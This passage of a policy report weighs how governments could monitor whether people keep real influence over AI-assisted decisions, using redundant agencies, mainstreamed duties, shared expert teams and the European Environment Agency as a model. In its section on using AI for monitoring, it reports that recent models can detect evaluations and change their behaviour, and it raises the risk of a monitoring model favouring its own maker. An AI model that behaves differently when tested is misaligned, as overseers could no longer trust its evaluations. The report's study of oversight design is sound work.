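| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Two guards are better than one under all three assumptions, which differ mostly in what they predict for larger guard forces. Bunn points out that no public data show how strong the effect is. The finding about two guards is much more reassuring for a government considering a second monitor than for one considering a sixth.

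Bunn also gives reasons why guards might become more effective in larger numbers. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to lose, and they might stay if there were more of them. Something similar could apply to agencies that have to publish unwelcome findings about their own government. An agency might soften a finding if it expected to be alone in reporting it, but be more willing to publish if it expected two others to report the same thing.

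Sagan's third reason is that people take more risks when they believe they have a backup. He argues that this contributed to the Challenger disaster. Engineers had raised concerns about a rubber seal in cold weather, but managers were reassured by the second seal behind it, which the cold also stiffened. A ministry might likewise hand more decisions to AI because three agencies were watching for problems, even though none of them was watching that ministry closely.

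Ghaffarzadegan simulated all three mechanisms in *How a System Backfires*. Failures that disable the whole force made security worse as the number of guards grew, and shirking wasted money and aggravated the problem. Overconfidence did not reduce security by itself, but it left the system more exposed to a shared failure. The simulation uses Sagan's hypotheses and no data from real sites, so it shows that Sagan's argument is coherent but not how often the problem occurs. It also assumes that the capacity to vet guards stays fixed as the force grows, which raises the risk of hiring an infiltrator. A government that added monitors without training more specialists would similarly stretch its existing ones.

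Governments could measure some of these effects directly. American nuclear sites hold mock attacks with harmless weapons, and Bunn suggests using them to find out how performance changes with the number of guards. A statistics office could similarly add an artificial decline to copies of old data and check which agencies find it. The share of declines that each agency missed would estimate q, and the share that they all missed would help estimate β. If the agencies knew they were being tested, they would probably try harder, so the office should mix the altered files with ordinary ones. The test couldn't reveal a decline that none of the data recorded.

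### Overlap as waste

American law has long treated overlap as a fault. *5 USC 901*, the statute on reorganising the government, lists eliminating "overlapping and duplication of effort" among its purposes. In *Senate Hearing 112-531*, the committee's chairman, Joseph Lieberman, did not expect anyone to disagree that the federal government had too much duplication.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, must report every year on duplication, overlap and fragmentation. GAO's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) estimates that action on its recommendations since 2011 has produced about $774.3 billion in financial benefits. This is much weaker evidence against overlap than it appears, because the total also includes other savings and extra revenue, and GAO calls the estimates rough. Seventeen of the report's 38 new topics concern duplication, overlap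 or fragmentation. The largest possible saving among its examples of work still to be done, $156.9 billion over ten years, would come from changing what Medicare pays for the same service in different places, which has little to do with whether two agencies do the same job.

GAO also accepts that it may be appropriate for several agencies to work in the same area. It objects to overlap that nobody manages, and gives consumer scams as an example. Thirteen agencies try to combat scams but don't work together on data about how common scams are, and the government has no overall strategy. GAO recommended that the FBI lead the development of a strategy and work with two other agencies on a single estimate of how many people are affected.

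Thirteen monitors of human influence could fail in the same way, each producing its own figures but none able to determine whether people were losing influence. But a single estimate would be a poor replacement for the separate ones. The gap between surveys of American firms and workers gave researchers reason to doubt the Census Bureau's early figures on AI use. It would be better to publish a joint estimate alongside the separate results and require the agencies to explain large differences between them.

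Chin and colleagues divide control into sensing, decision-making and intervention, and warn that decision-makers can become paralysed. Overlapping monitors improve only sensing. If their reports conflicted, they could even give a reluctant government an excuse to wait for more evidence.

Overlap makes most sense for a few indicators where a missed change would be harmful and hard to reverse, such as whether officials can still do a job without AI. The second monitor should have different data and a duty to publish, so that it can't leave the work to the first. For routine figures, such as how many firms have bought AI software, one good survey is probably enough. A second body could also continue some of the monitoring if a government closed the first.

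### Whether monitors of AI would be independent

Many monitors of AI may depend on data from the same few companies, so monitors in different jurisdictions could appear independent but draw on much the same information. California's unemployment tracker already uses Anthropic's data. The British government hopes to get data from AI companies, and the proposed EU unit would seek it too.

Suppose the companies' software classed a conversation as "drafting" whenever a user asked for a document, even if the user also let the AI decide what the document should recommend. Every monitor that used the data would then miss that the user had handed over the decision. If shared flaws like this caused 80% of the agencies' misses, β would be 0.8, and three agencies would detect a real decline with probability 0.60, little better than the 0.5 for a single agency.

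Shared data would also make agreement between the agencies weaker evidence. Suppose 80% of each agency's false alarms also came from the shared source. Requiring two of three to agree would reduce the chance of a false alarm from 0.1 to only about 0.08, compared with 0.028 if their errors were independent. A change in how one company counted its users could appear in three reports in the same month, and journalists might reasonably write that three separate bodies had confirmed the finding.

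Using the same AI tools could have a similar effect, even if the agencies use different data. An agency that wants to know how often a person made the final decision in thousands of government files would probably use a language model to sort them. If three agencies used the same model, they could all make the same mistakes, just as Ariane 5's two computers failed because of the same software fault. Models from different companies might be safer, but companies train them on much of the same text, so the agencies would need to check whether the models make the same mistakes.

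One inexpensive check is to have people classify a random sample of the files each year without seeing the model's answers. With 400 files, the estimated share of human decisions would have a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points, which is precise enough to reveal a serious fault in the model but not a small drift. The reviewers must be people who still know the work well enough to disagree with the software.

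Some evidence, including household surveys, payroll records and tests with planted errors, does not pass through AI companies. These sources have their own flaws, but a change in one company's usage data would not affect them. A hub could use the companies' data for its main report while a university group ran a smaller household survey with separate funding and its own questions. The group should publish its results before it sees the hub's, because analysts who know the official figure may be tempted to adjust their own towards it.

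## Making it every agency's duty or creating a dedicated unit

Most of the bodies that could monitor human influence already have another job. An employment ministry would still have to run its training schemes if a law also required it to watch for gradual disempowerment. Mainstreaming means making a cross-cutting concern part of every agency's ordinary work. It needs no new institution, so it looks like the cheapest way to set up dispersed monitoring. Governments, development banks and the EU have tried it for decades with gender equality and the environment, but evaluators have repeatedly found that agencies neglect the added duty.

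### Why agencies neglect what is hard to measure

People can neglect a task without being lazy or hostile to it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. If the employer rewards the measured tasks, the worker spends more time on them and less on the others. One of their examples is paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics expected this to make teachers drill the tested skills and spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking.

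Suppose an office has 100 hours a week to divide between closing complaints and checking whether its caseworkers still question the AI's advice. Each extra hour on a task adds less than the one before, so let t hours on a task be worth 10√t to the public. Spending 50 hours on each task is then worth about 141, while spending all 100 on complaints is worth 100. But if the ministry sets the office's budget by the number of complaints it closes, and can't see how well it does the checking, the office has a strong reason to spend all its time on complaints.

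Dropping the reward could help even if staff then worked less hard. If they put in 80 hours and split them evenly, as the ministry asked, the result would be worth 126. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly conclude that a fixed salary can be better than performance pay even when the employer has a good measure of some of the work.

They also consider changing the jobs instead of the rewards. The employer gives the tasks that are easiest to measure to one person and the rest to another, so that neither gains by neglecting one kind of task for the other. This supports a dedicated observatory, but only for work that can move out of the agencies. For example, an observatory could interpret a survey of caseworkers, but only the caseworkers' own office can record which AI recommendations they rejected.

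*Too Many Things to Do* (Biber 2009) applies the theory to American federal agencies. The theory predicts that an agency will do worst on goals that are hard to measure and interfere with its main goals. This would be true even if the agency shared all of the legislature's aims, because its rewards would still depend on what outsiders could measure. The theory fits government only loosely, since legislatures have blunt tools such as budget cuts and unpleasant hearings, and using them takes up legislators' time.

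Human influence will often be in this worst position. A caseworker who reads the file before approving the AI's decision closes fewer cases, and careful reading is hard to measure. But monitoring human influence sometimes helps an organization with its main work, and mainstreaming has the best chance there. For example, a hospital that records when doctors reject an AI's advice also learns where the AI is unreliable, so it has its own reason to keep the records.

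### Gender equality after the Beijing conference

The UN's 1995 conference on women in Beijing made mainstreaming the primary strategy for gender equality, and nearly every aid donor and most governments adopted it. Supporters wanted to move the subject out of small specialist offices and into decisions about roads, budgets and courts.

Risby and Todd (2011) reviewed donors' record on gender mainstreaming in *Mainstreaming Gender Equality*, a working paper for the African Development Bank. They found about 100 evaluations from 1990 to 2010 and kept the 26 that dealt specifically with gender or women across an organisation or theme. They looked in each for four things that mainstreaming was supposed to need: committed leaders, enough money and staff, suitable procedures, and incentives to use them.

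All four were usually weak. Senior managers endorsed the policy and then turned to other priorities, which people in the field call "policy evaporation". Responsibility often went to consultants, junior staff or part-timers. Organisations wrote checklists and manuals, used them briefly and gradually stopped. Project staff often included gender in a design to get it approved, then dropped it once the project began. Nobody monitored the results, so there was no evidence that the work mattered, and interest fell further.

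Gender work did better in education and health, where its effects were easier to monitor. The multitask theory would predict this, though those fields may also have had more sympathetic staff. A larger limitation of the review is that donors had recorded so little about results that Risby and Todd could mostly assess only procedures. Another, which they warn about, is that hardly any donor had built the popular remedy, a proper system of accountability and incentives, so it was almost entirely hypothetical.

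The EU committed itself to mainstreaming in the same period, and its treaty requires it to promote equality between women and men in all its activities. The European Court of Auditors' *Gender mainstreaming in the EU budget* (2021) examined whether mainstreaming had affected spending from 2014 onwards. Only six of the 129 impact assessments that the European Commission's internal quality board reviewed in 2017 and 2018 mentioned gender equality. The EU's 58 spending programmes reported on more than 1,000 indicators, of which 29 concerned gender, and the Commission's proposals for the next seven-year budget kept ten of those.

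A shortage of data doesn't explain this, because Eurostat already broke down by sex about two thirds of its 2,786 datasets on the main areas of social policy. But only one of the impact assessments that the auditors read in detail seemed to have used such figures. Better indicators of human influence could also go unused if the agencies receiving them had no reason to consult them.

The Commission had a group of representatives from its departments to coordinate the work. The group was supposed to steer and monitor mainstreaming but had no authority to do so, and few of its members were formally responsible for gender equality in their own departments. It was meant to consider publishing a progress report in 2017 but never published one.

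Measurement by existing agencies has lasted in some places. Since 2004 Sweden's annual budget bill has included an annex, prepared by the finance ministry, that shows how income, pensions and taxes divide between women and men. Preparing the annex is a much narrower duty than promoting equality in everything the ministry does, and anyone can see whether the ministry has done it. Similarly, it would be easier to check whether an agency had published a particular figure about human influence each year than whether it had taken human influence into account.

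### Scores and targets

Some organisations responded to policy evaporation by scoring their own projects. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, compared evaluations that four development banks completed in 2024 and 2025. Between 2012 and 2023 the share of World Bank operations designed with some gender element rose from 44% to 93%. At the Asian Development Bank it rose from 49% to 99%.

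Much of the increase was shallow. At the World Bank, low-scoring projects became more common relative to more ambitious ones. A low-scoring project did nothing about inequality, though it might count its female beneficiaries and consult some women. Asian Development Bank staff added meaningless gender indicators to get loans approved. At the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN lender, the time and money for designing projects fell as compliance rose. The African Development Bank (2020) had earlier reported that projects with nominal actions and no discernible effect could count as having mainstreamed gender.

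The share of government AI projects with a named human reviewer could rise to 99% in the same way, without any more real checking.

Since 1970, the National Environmental Policy Act has required every US federal agency to consider the environmental effects of its actions and to write an impact statement for major actions. It also requires agencies to give appropriate consideration to environmental values that nobody has yet quantified. Outsiders can check whether a statement exists and what it leaves out, but an agency that has described the damage properly may still go ahead. Biber notes that Congress later gave all agencies further duties, on matters including paperwork, freedom of information and small businesses. A duty on human influence would have to compete with all of these.

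The EU set a target of spending at least 20% of its 2014–2020 budget on climate action, and the Commission later reported that it had spent €216 billion, or 20.1%. In *Climate spending in the 2014-2020 EU budget* (2022), the European Court of Auditors concluded that this figure was too high by at least €72 billion, a third of the reported total, and that the true share was around 13%.

The error came mostly from how the Commission weighted spending. It counted 100% of the money it expected to help the climate significantly, 40% of the money it expected to help moderately, and none of the rest. Over 80% of the overstatement was in agriculture, although farm emissions had not fallen since 2010.

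| Farm spending | Reported as climate action | Likely overstatement, according to the auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Payments for "greening" farm practices | €28 billion | None under the Commission's method |
| Other direct payments, subject to environmental rules | €17.5 billion | €17.5 billion |
| Support for farms in difficult areas, such as those with natural constraints | €16.1 billion | €16.1 billion |
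| Agri-environment and climate schemes | €15.7 billion | €9.4 billion |

For the direct payments, an arbitrary weight produced a large number. The Commission assumed that 20% of the money made a moderate contribution, so it counted 40% of that 20%, or 8% of the total. It took the 20% from the penalty for breaking environmental rules, but actual penalties were well below that, and farmers often received only a warning. According to some studies, even the greening payments, which passed, had changed farming practices on only 2–5% of farmland. The auditors call their own estimates indicative because they depend heavily on judgement.

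Departments could make the same mistake with human influence. Suppose a department makes 100,000 decisions a year with AI and classes 30,000 as fully under human control, 50,000 as partly so and 20,000 as automatic. It would report that people controlled 50% of its decisions if it used the EU's weights. If a check then found that officials had approved everything in the middle group without reading it, the figure would be 30%.

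Still, the climate target probably did more good than having no target. In November 2022 the auditors compared how five priorities had fared in 11 spending programmes, according to The Brussels Times' *The Commission needs to improve budget reporting on cross-cutting policy priorities*. EUobserver's *Gender equality least-included goal in EU budget, auditors find* reports that gender equality was the least well covered and, unlike climate and biodiversity, had no spending target. Nobody could calculate a total for gender because the departments that gave estimates had used different methods. The climate total was wrong, but the auditors could correct it because the Commission had published a figure and the weights used to calculate it.

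### Specialist units that others ignore

Mainstreaming was a response to the failure of dedicated units. In the 1970s the US Agency for International Development had an office for women in development, with a mandate to bring women into all the agency's projects. According to a 1981 account quoted by Risby and Todd, the office never had more than $1 million a year for its programme and could only urge others to act. Much of its data came from field missions that resisted its work and where "paper compliance is a developed art". Women's projects tended to become small additions to otherwise unchanged aid programmes.

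The EU's European Institute for Gender Equality, which has operated since 2010, is a closer equivalent to a dedicated observatory. Its database covers 1,888 indicators, and it publishes an index that combines work, money, knowledge, time, power and health. EU countries scored 67.4 out of 100 on average in 2019, up 5.4 points since 2005. The institute shows that a specialist body can measure a broad social condition consistently for years while most departments pay it little attention.

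The Commission rarely used the institute's tools. In 2019 the institute developed a system to track how much EU money went to gender equality, and several member states tested it. The Commission strongly advised the institute not to publish it, and at the same time set up its own group on tracking the spending without involving the institute. The Commission's later task force on equality also left the institute out.

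An observatory of human influence should therefore have a legal right to publish its methods and results without government permission. It would also need a way to check what agencies told it, such as drawing its own sample of case files, or it could end up like the American aid office, compiling forms from people who had learned how to fill them in.

Critics of dedicated units also fear that other agencies will treat the matter as settled once a unit exists. This is plausible, much as extra guards may relax when they expect others to do the work, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that agencies ignore such units. Very few Commission departments had staff explicitly responsible for gender equality, but they might have had no more without the institute. Testing this would require comparing agencies before and after a unit was created, and the evaluations of gender mainstreaming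 mostly lacked even basic data on results.

### UN Women

The United Nations tried to strengthen its specialist work on gender by combining it in one dedicated unit. In July 2010 the General Assembly created UN Women from four existing bodies, according to the UN Chief Executives Board's *UN Women*. Member states recognised $500 million a year as the minimum it needed, according to UN Women's *UN Creates New Structure for Empowerment of Women*. That was double the combined budget of the four bodies. According to the UN record of the vote, UN Women would also coordinate gender work across the UN system, including mainstreaming.

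Most of the money arrived, and UN Women spent $669 million in 2024. Coordination has been harder. Fos Feminista (2026), a campaign group, says that UN Women's coordinating role covers more than 40 UN bodies. A largely voluntary plan for closer coordination began in 2024. According to *power dynamics and gender biases*, in the newsletter Gender and Geopolitics, a UN assessment judged after little more than a year that the plan was not working. The newsletter is partisan, but its account is consistent with the experience of the Commission's powerless coordinating group.

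That assessment was part of a proposal to merge UN Women with the UN Population Fund, which works on reproductive health, population data and violence against women. Secretary-General António Guterres wants to cut costs after the United States withdrew funding. The UN80 Initiative's *Preliminary Findings from the Strategic Merger Assessment of UNFPA and UN Women* (2026) described the two bodies' roles as complementary, with separate governance, operations and funding. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Controversy Over Merger Of UN Women And UNFPA Continues* that the April version found fairly little overlap in their work but considered a merger technically sound under certain conditions, including keeping both mandates.

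The assessment expected the merger to save $32–38 million a year once complete, less than 2% of what the two bodies spent in 2024. A separate report for their executive boards found that closer cooperation without a merger could save a significant amount too. More than 1,400 feminist organisations and individuals asked Guterres to withdraw the proposal, partly because they feared it would create "one larger, more exposed target".

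The multitask problem is another reason for caution. The four bodies that formed UN Women all worked on gender equality, but the Population Fund also supports health services, which are easier to count than changes in how 40 other organisations behave. The Fund spends more than twice as much as UN Women. If one head and one budget covered both, UN Women's coordinating work would be the easiest to neglect. A government would run a similar risk if it put an observatory of human influence inside a larger AI agency that also tested models or promoted adoption.

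Even a well-funded unit can't make politicians pay attention. In autumn 2026 a UN committee held a debate on poverty whose agenda explicitly included women in development, but very few speakers mentioned gender, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *UNGA81* (2026). The lack of attention probably has more to do with a political backlash than with how the UN organises its work.

### Adding human influence to existing duties

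The UN's 1997 principles called for mainstreaming alongside specialist units, and a design that Risby and Todd quote combines a central unit that monitors policy with gender specialists throughout the organisation. Few organisations have adopted the full design. The nearest example in the auditors' report is the Commission's former development department, which had its own gender unit and used the share of its projects that promoted equality as one of its three key performance indicators. The auditors contrast it with other departments, but development aid was outside their audit, so they did not test whether the department achieved more. The development banks' experience is also a reason to doubt its indicator.

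The evidence for mixed designs therefore comes mainly from what went wrong when parts of them were missing. This is weaker than evidence of success, but the same gaps appear in enough organisations to suggest what a duty to monitor human influence would need.

A law could require a few named bodies, such as the courts service, the benefits agency and the health service, to report on human influence, and specify one or two figures for each. Some agencies, such as a weather service, have little to report. The Center for Global Development makes a similar argument about gender policy. It recommends ending blanket mainstreaming, since not every project suits gender objectives, and concentrating resources on priorities.

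The auditors found that it was easier to build gender equality into EU programmes where the law spelled out what officials had to do. The general rules for the EU's regional and social funds, for example, required countries to consider equality when selecting and monitoring projects. The auditors still found little information on results, so a law on human influence should specify what figure to publish as well as what procedure to follow.

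Each agency would need **a named senior official with a budget**. In gender work on aid projects, junior staff struggled to have influence, and many evaluators could not find out how much money, if any, the work had received. AI specialists are scarce, but the official wouldn't have to be one. They would have to know the agency's records and be able to get time from the people who keep them.

A central unit should check the agencies' figures. It should set the definitions, examine a sample of decisions itself and publish every agency's result, leaving a blank for any agency that sent nothing. A power to block other agencies' decisions would be more likely to force a change, but Biber warns that it brings litigation and other drawbacks. A unit that only measures doesn't need that power, provided it doesn't depend on the agencies' own classifications.

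Governments should publish the scores but be careful about tying rewards to them. If a department's budget depended on how often staff rejected AI advice, staff would reject good advice to raise their department's score. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, weak rewards work better than strong ones when important parts of a job are hard to measure.

A cheaper measure also follows from the model, in which an employer can encourage a neglected task by rewarding it or by rewarding competing tasks less. Many governments now press departments to save money with AI, and a manager with a savings target will find it hard to justify paying people to check the AI's work. A ministry could exclude the cost of checking when it calculates savings, so that managers would not have to choose between checking and meeting the target.

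Since nobody has properly tested the full combination, a government could introduce it in stages. It could require twenty agencies to publish the figure from the start, but give only ten of them, chosen at random, a senior official and a budget in the first two years. The central unit would then check a sample of files from all twenty. Ten agencies in each group is too few to detect a small difference, but the comparison would show whether the agencies without the extra support were mostly submitting blanks or figures that failed the check.

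## Where the expertise would sit

A central unit that checks agencies' figures needs staff who can tell when a figure is misleading. Some need to know how AI systems work and how organisations deploy them. Others need to know how to run surveys and separate causes from coincidences. Someone also has to know what normal practice looks like in courts, banks, benefits offices and newsrooms. Few people know all of this, and those who know parts of it mostly work for different organisations.

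### Why one figure needs several specialists

Suppose caseworkers at a benefits agency rejected 8% of an AI system's recommendations last year and 4% this year. If they reject only wrong recommendations, the rejection rate is the share of recommendations that are wrong multiplied by the share of those that caseworkers catch. Last year 10% were wrong and caseworkers caught 80% of them, which gives 8%. This year's 4% could mean that the AI got only 5% wrong and caseworkers still caught 80% of its mistakes, or that it still got 10% wrong and caseworkers caught only 40%.

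Planting errors among the recommendations would settle the question. An AI specialist could find out whether the supplier had changed the model and design errors like those the new version makes. A statistician would calculate that 50 planted errors give a standard error of about 7 percentage points, which is enough to tell a catch rate of 80% from one of 40%. But someone who knows benefits law would have to judge whether a competent caseworker should catch a given planted error. The same person might know that the agency had moved its hardest claims to another team in March.

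Knowledge of the field can also reveal that a system measures the wrong thing. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, describe a Latin American child-welfare model that scored 3.9 million children using 280 variables. Their audit found that in practice the model detected poverty. A model that detects poverty can still predict its chosen target well, so a test of accuracy alone might have missed the problem.

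### What a single employer can offer

The UK's AI Security Institute shows how much expertise one well-funded body can recruit. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put its staff at roughly 100 and its government backing at £360 million. The institute counts more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, the institute was the only non-American government organisation with access for safety testing, and it published findings six days after the announcement. A company is unlikely to give such access to fourteen regulators.

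The AI Security Institute pays its specialists more by adding a technical allowance to a base salary. Its *Research Assistant* advertisement offers £65,000–75,000, of which £37,150 is base salary, for a post that requires only a bachelor's degree. The Department for Transport's *Senior Assistant Economist* (2026) offered £44,241 for a post in Birmingham. A government can make an exception to normal pay more easily for one institute than for twenty agencies, where a lone AI specialist might earn more than their manager and have no senior colleague to learn from.

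Even the security institute can't match AI companies' pay. Its maximum salary below senior leadership is £145,000, or about $195,000. Anthropic's *Research Economist, Economic Research* (2026) offered $275,000–370,000 in February, and its *Transformative AI Research Economist, Economic Research* (2026) offered $300,000–405,000 in May. The person who runs the AI Economics Institute may earn less than either economist, since the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Director, AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* gives a maximum of £162,500, about $219,000 at the same exchange rate. Many of the security institute's staff turned down far higher pay for what some call a "tour of duty". That is encouraging for recruitment, but people on a tour of duty eventually leave, and monitoring slow change requires some staff who stay.

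Civil service rules also make hiring harder. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, Peter Wallich, a former adviser at the AI Security Institute, mentions rigid promotion structures and name-blind recruitment, which can hide unusual technical talent. The institute has tried a quicker form of hiring approval that keeps the interviews. Its August advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, requires a security clearance for which applicants should normally have lived in the UK for five years. An observatory of human influence would handle few national secrets and could probably do without that rule.

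Despite its name, the institute's Human Influence team studies AI's influence on people's attitudes and behaviour. It runs large randomised trials, including work on persuasion and on whether people follow chatbots' personal advice. The job advertisement requires knowledge of AI models, human experiments and advanced statistics, but no experience of a field such as law or welfare. The team could help an observatory design experiments, but it would need help interpreting what happens in a benefits office.

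Most countries would also have much less to spend. The institute's American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. Galdon Clavell and Magaard give the same figure as the average budget of AI safety institutes, with staffs of a few dozen. A staff of thirty covering ten fields would have three people per field, and fewer once some were assigned to manage the surveys and write the report.

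### What sectoral agencies know and lack

Regulators can often demand records, but the AI Security Institute can't. It has no regulatory power, and companies don't tell it how they train their leading models. The US Food and Drug Administration requires evidence before it authorises a medical device and can order a recall afterwards. By early 2025 it had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compared six arrangements for overseeing AI and rated the agency's accountability as strong. Most of these devices do one narrow task, and the agency's reviewers can still assess how well they perform. The ratings are one person's judgement, and the agency has had decades to develop its methods.

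Many regulators lack the technical skills to make similar use of their powers. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, covers 130 central banks and other financial regulators. Of these, 48% were only exploring AI or not using it at all, and many named a lack of training (48%) or talent (47%) as an obstacle to their own use of it. Most also said that limited expertise or resources made it hard to monitor AI in the firms they supervise, according to National Technology News' *AI adoption by financial regulators lagging, report finds*.

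Knowing a field doesn't guarantee that an agency will worry about the right things. In the Cambridge survey, 60% of traditional financial institutions were concerned about losing human oversight and collectively forgetting skills, but only 42% of regulators were. The institutions may see more of these problems, so a monitor should also talk to people who do the work.

The shortage of skills is partly due to how governments have spent money. If the fourteen British bodies asked for AI plans in 2024 had shared that year's £10 million equally, each would have received about £700,000, enough to pay fewer than five people for a year at the AI Security Institute's top rate. The Regulatory Innovation Office (2025), which helps new products through regulation, later provided up to £3.6 million for regulators' AI projects. The energy regulator is using its share to speed up infrastructure funding,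 and the aviation regulator will use AI to analyse accident reports. None of the projects listed would measure how much people still decide. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute alone was promised an additional £120 million.

American statistical agencies have the survey skills that a monitor needs, but they have been losing staff. Pierson, Bowen and colleagues (2026), in *2026 Midyear Update*, found that all 13 principal agencies had shrunk since January 2025.

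| Agency | What a monitor might need from it | Staff in 2024 | Staff in July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Wages and employment | 2,321 | 1,846 | −20% |
| Census Bureau | Firms' use of AI | 13,232 | 10,683 | −19% |
| Bureau of Economic Analysis | Labour share of GDP | 473 | 374 | −21% |
| National Center for Education Statistics | AI in schools | About 100 | 12 | −88% |

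The Bureau of Labor Statistics alone lost 475 people, more than four times the AI Security Institute's staff. Those who left included both experienced staff who trained others and recent recruits with the newest technical skills. Seven agencies are hiring again, but only six of the 13 had permanent heads in July. Spreading expertise across departments did not protect it, because one administration's policies affected every agency at once. An American observatory might find good recruits among the statisticians who left, but it would still depend on surveys run by their former colleagues.

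### Economists who move to AI companies

AI companies are recruiting from the same small group of experts. Between May and July 2026, Google hired the economist Alexander Imas, and Anthropic hired Chad Jones and Anton Korinek (Tiku, 2026, *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*). All three had studied the effects of advanced AI as independent academics and are on leave from their universities. Besides better pay, companies can offer data that universities don't have. In its *Economist* advertisement, for example, OpenAI promises work with "novel, large-scale datasets".

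Such hires may lead companies to publish more, which would help any monitor, but they leave fewer people outside the companies who can question the results. Stephen Casper, a Harvard professor, told Tiku that even the prospect of a job at an AI company can narrow what academics study and recommend. Brad Carson, who chairs a political group backed by Anthropic, said former academics had sent him papers that their new employers would not let them publish. He didn't name the companies, so his account is weak evidence of how often this happens.

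A monitor may not need to outbid AI companies for every kind of expert. Pamela Mishkin, who once led OpenAI's economic research team, said that watching an employer redesign its workflow can show whether an AI agent is about to replace an outsourced worker, which usage data can't. People trained in fieldwork could do that without access to a company's servers, and most cost much less to hire than an AI researcher.

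### Secondments, shared teams and pooled studies

The AI specialists and statisticians would be best placed in one team, with most of the field knowledge left in the agencies. Suppose each of ten agencies needs an AI specialist for three days every two weeks. None could justify a full-time post, but together they need three full-time specialists. Experts on benefits law, court procedure or journalism could not be shared in the same way, because they could not do one another's work.

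Secondments could connect the two groups. *UK Government brings further AI capability into public services* (Nuthi, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the British government announced year-long placements for AI fellows through the Alan Turing Institute. The fellows will apply AI to public services, but a monitor could use similar placements. It would probably gain more by bringing a court clerk or benefits caseworker into the central team, since they already earn ordinary public salaries and would return with new technical knowledge. Overlapping two-year terms would avoid replacing everyone between annual reports. Secondments from AI companies would be riskier, because the person might soon return to a firm whose figures they had checked.

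**A shared technical team** is an older idea. *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI*, which draws on interviews, proposed a hub for all regulators at a politically independent institution. The hub would train staff, look for gaps in regulation and build shared AI tools. Britain's digital regulators already cooperate on a smaller scale through a forum. According to IT Brief UK, their joint work covers how to detect harm to consumers and how to test AI tools before wider use. A shared team would face competing requests, and urgent investigations would usually take priority over yearly measurements. The agencies should therefore reserve some of the team's time in advance for monitoring.

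Pooled studies would let agencies buy skills that none of them needs all year. If designing a planted-error study cost £200,000 and running it cost £50,000 per agency, ten agencies working separately would spend £2.5 million. Sharing one design under a single contract, they would spend £700,000 and get comparable results. But a flaw in that design would affect all ten agencies, so an independent statistician should review the design before it is used.

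Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite a 2024 government count of 524 British firms selling AI assurance, with more than 12,500 employees, that could do the work. They argue that the capacity to evaluate AI grows when someone pays for it. Their organisation sells such evaluations, so they have an interest in the argument, but the size of the British market supports it. The report of the child-welfare audit they delivered in March 2020 has never been released, which suggests that any contract should commit the agency to publishing the study whatever it finds.

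### Using AI to do the monitoring

AI could greatly reduce the number of staff a monitor needs. Suppose a monitor checks who made the final decision in 400 files for each of ten types of decision at each of 20 agencies, or 80,000 files in total. At ten minutes per file, reading them would take about 13,300 hours, or a year of full-time work for eight people. If a language model classified the files and people checked 400 from each agency, they would need about 1,330 hours, which is less than one full-time job.

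Regulators are already moving in this direction, usually with models built by others. In the Cambridge survey, 65% built internal workflows on outside foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, and 48% used OpenAI's. FStech's *Regulators lag behind FSIs in AI adoption, report finds* reports that the Cambridge centre wants regulators to adopt AI agents so that they can respond at machine speed. That is a good reason to use agents to supervise markets that can crash in minutes, but a yearly measure of human influence leaves enough time for a person to read the files.

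The greater difficulty is that a monitor might use a company's model to judge decisions made with that same model. Rost calls this kind of problem self-referential, because the system under oversight is also part of the oversight. Disclosure works well when the only problem is that a company keeps a simple method secret, but it may not help here, since the monitor would rely on the model to interpret what the company disclosed.

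A monitor could test for bias by comparing the model's error rate on files from its own maker's systems with its error rate on other files. With 200 files of each kind and an error rate around 10%, the difference would have a standard error of 3 percentage points. A test of this size would reveal strong favouritism but not a slight preference. The test files should look like ordinary work because, as Rost notes, recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour.

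The figures could also stop being comparable over time if a supplier retires a model, because the monitor would have to switch to another that may classify the same files differently. An open-weight model would avoid this, because the monitor could keep an unchanged copy on its own computers, where confidential files would also be safer. A central team could run the model for all regulators, many of which would struggle to run one alone. In the Cambridge survey, 45% of regulators named technology and infrastructure as an obstacle.

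Whoever runs the model, people would still have to check a sample of its work. Retired judges and caseworkers could do some of the checking, since they know the job and no longer answer to the agency.

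## A central agency with a national network: the European Environment Agency

The European Environment Agency (EEA), an EU agency in Copenhagen, has reported on Europe's air, water and wildlife since the mid-1990s, but national bodies do most of the measuring. It supplies information and has no power to regulate. It is a working example of a central agency with a national network, and it has existed long enough for officials to have evaluated it several times.

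### How the law divides the work

European governments agreed in May 1990 to create the agency, in the Council of the European Communities' *Council Regulation (EEC) No 1210/90* (1990). Countries already had facilities for collecting environmental information, so the governments decided to link these in a network, Eionet, which the agency would coordinate. The regulation could not take effect until the governments agreed where to put the agency, which took more than three years. If a similar dispute delayed an observatory of human influence, the observatory would miss several years of early measurements.

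The current law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 401/2009* (2009), keeps the same basic structure. The agency collects and analyses the network's data, sets common criteria for assessing them, and publishes a report on the state of the environment, originally due every three years and now every five.

A management board decides what the agency works on. Each member country has one representative on the board, the European Commission has two, and the European Parliament picks two scientists. Most decisions need the votes of two thirds of the members. The board also appoints the executive director, whom the Commission proposes, but the director is responsible for preparing and publishing the five-yearly report. The regulation does not require governments to approve the report's findings line by line, as they do with the IPCC's summaries. A monitor of human influence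 over AI-run systems would need at least this much independence from governments.

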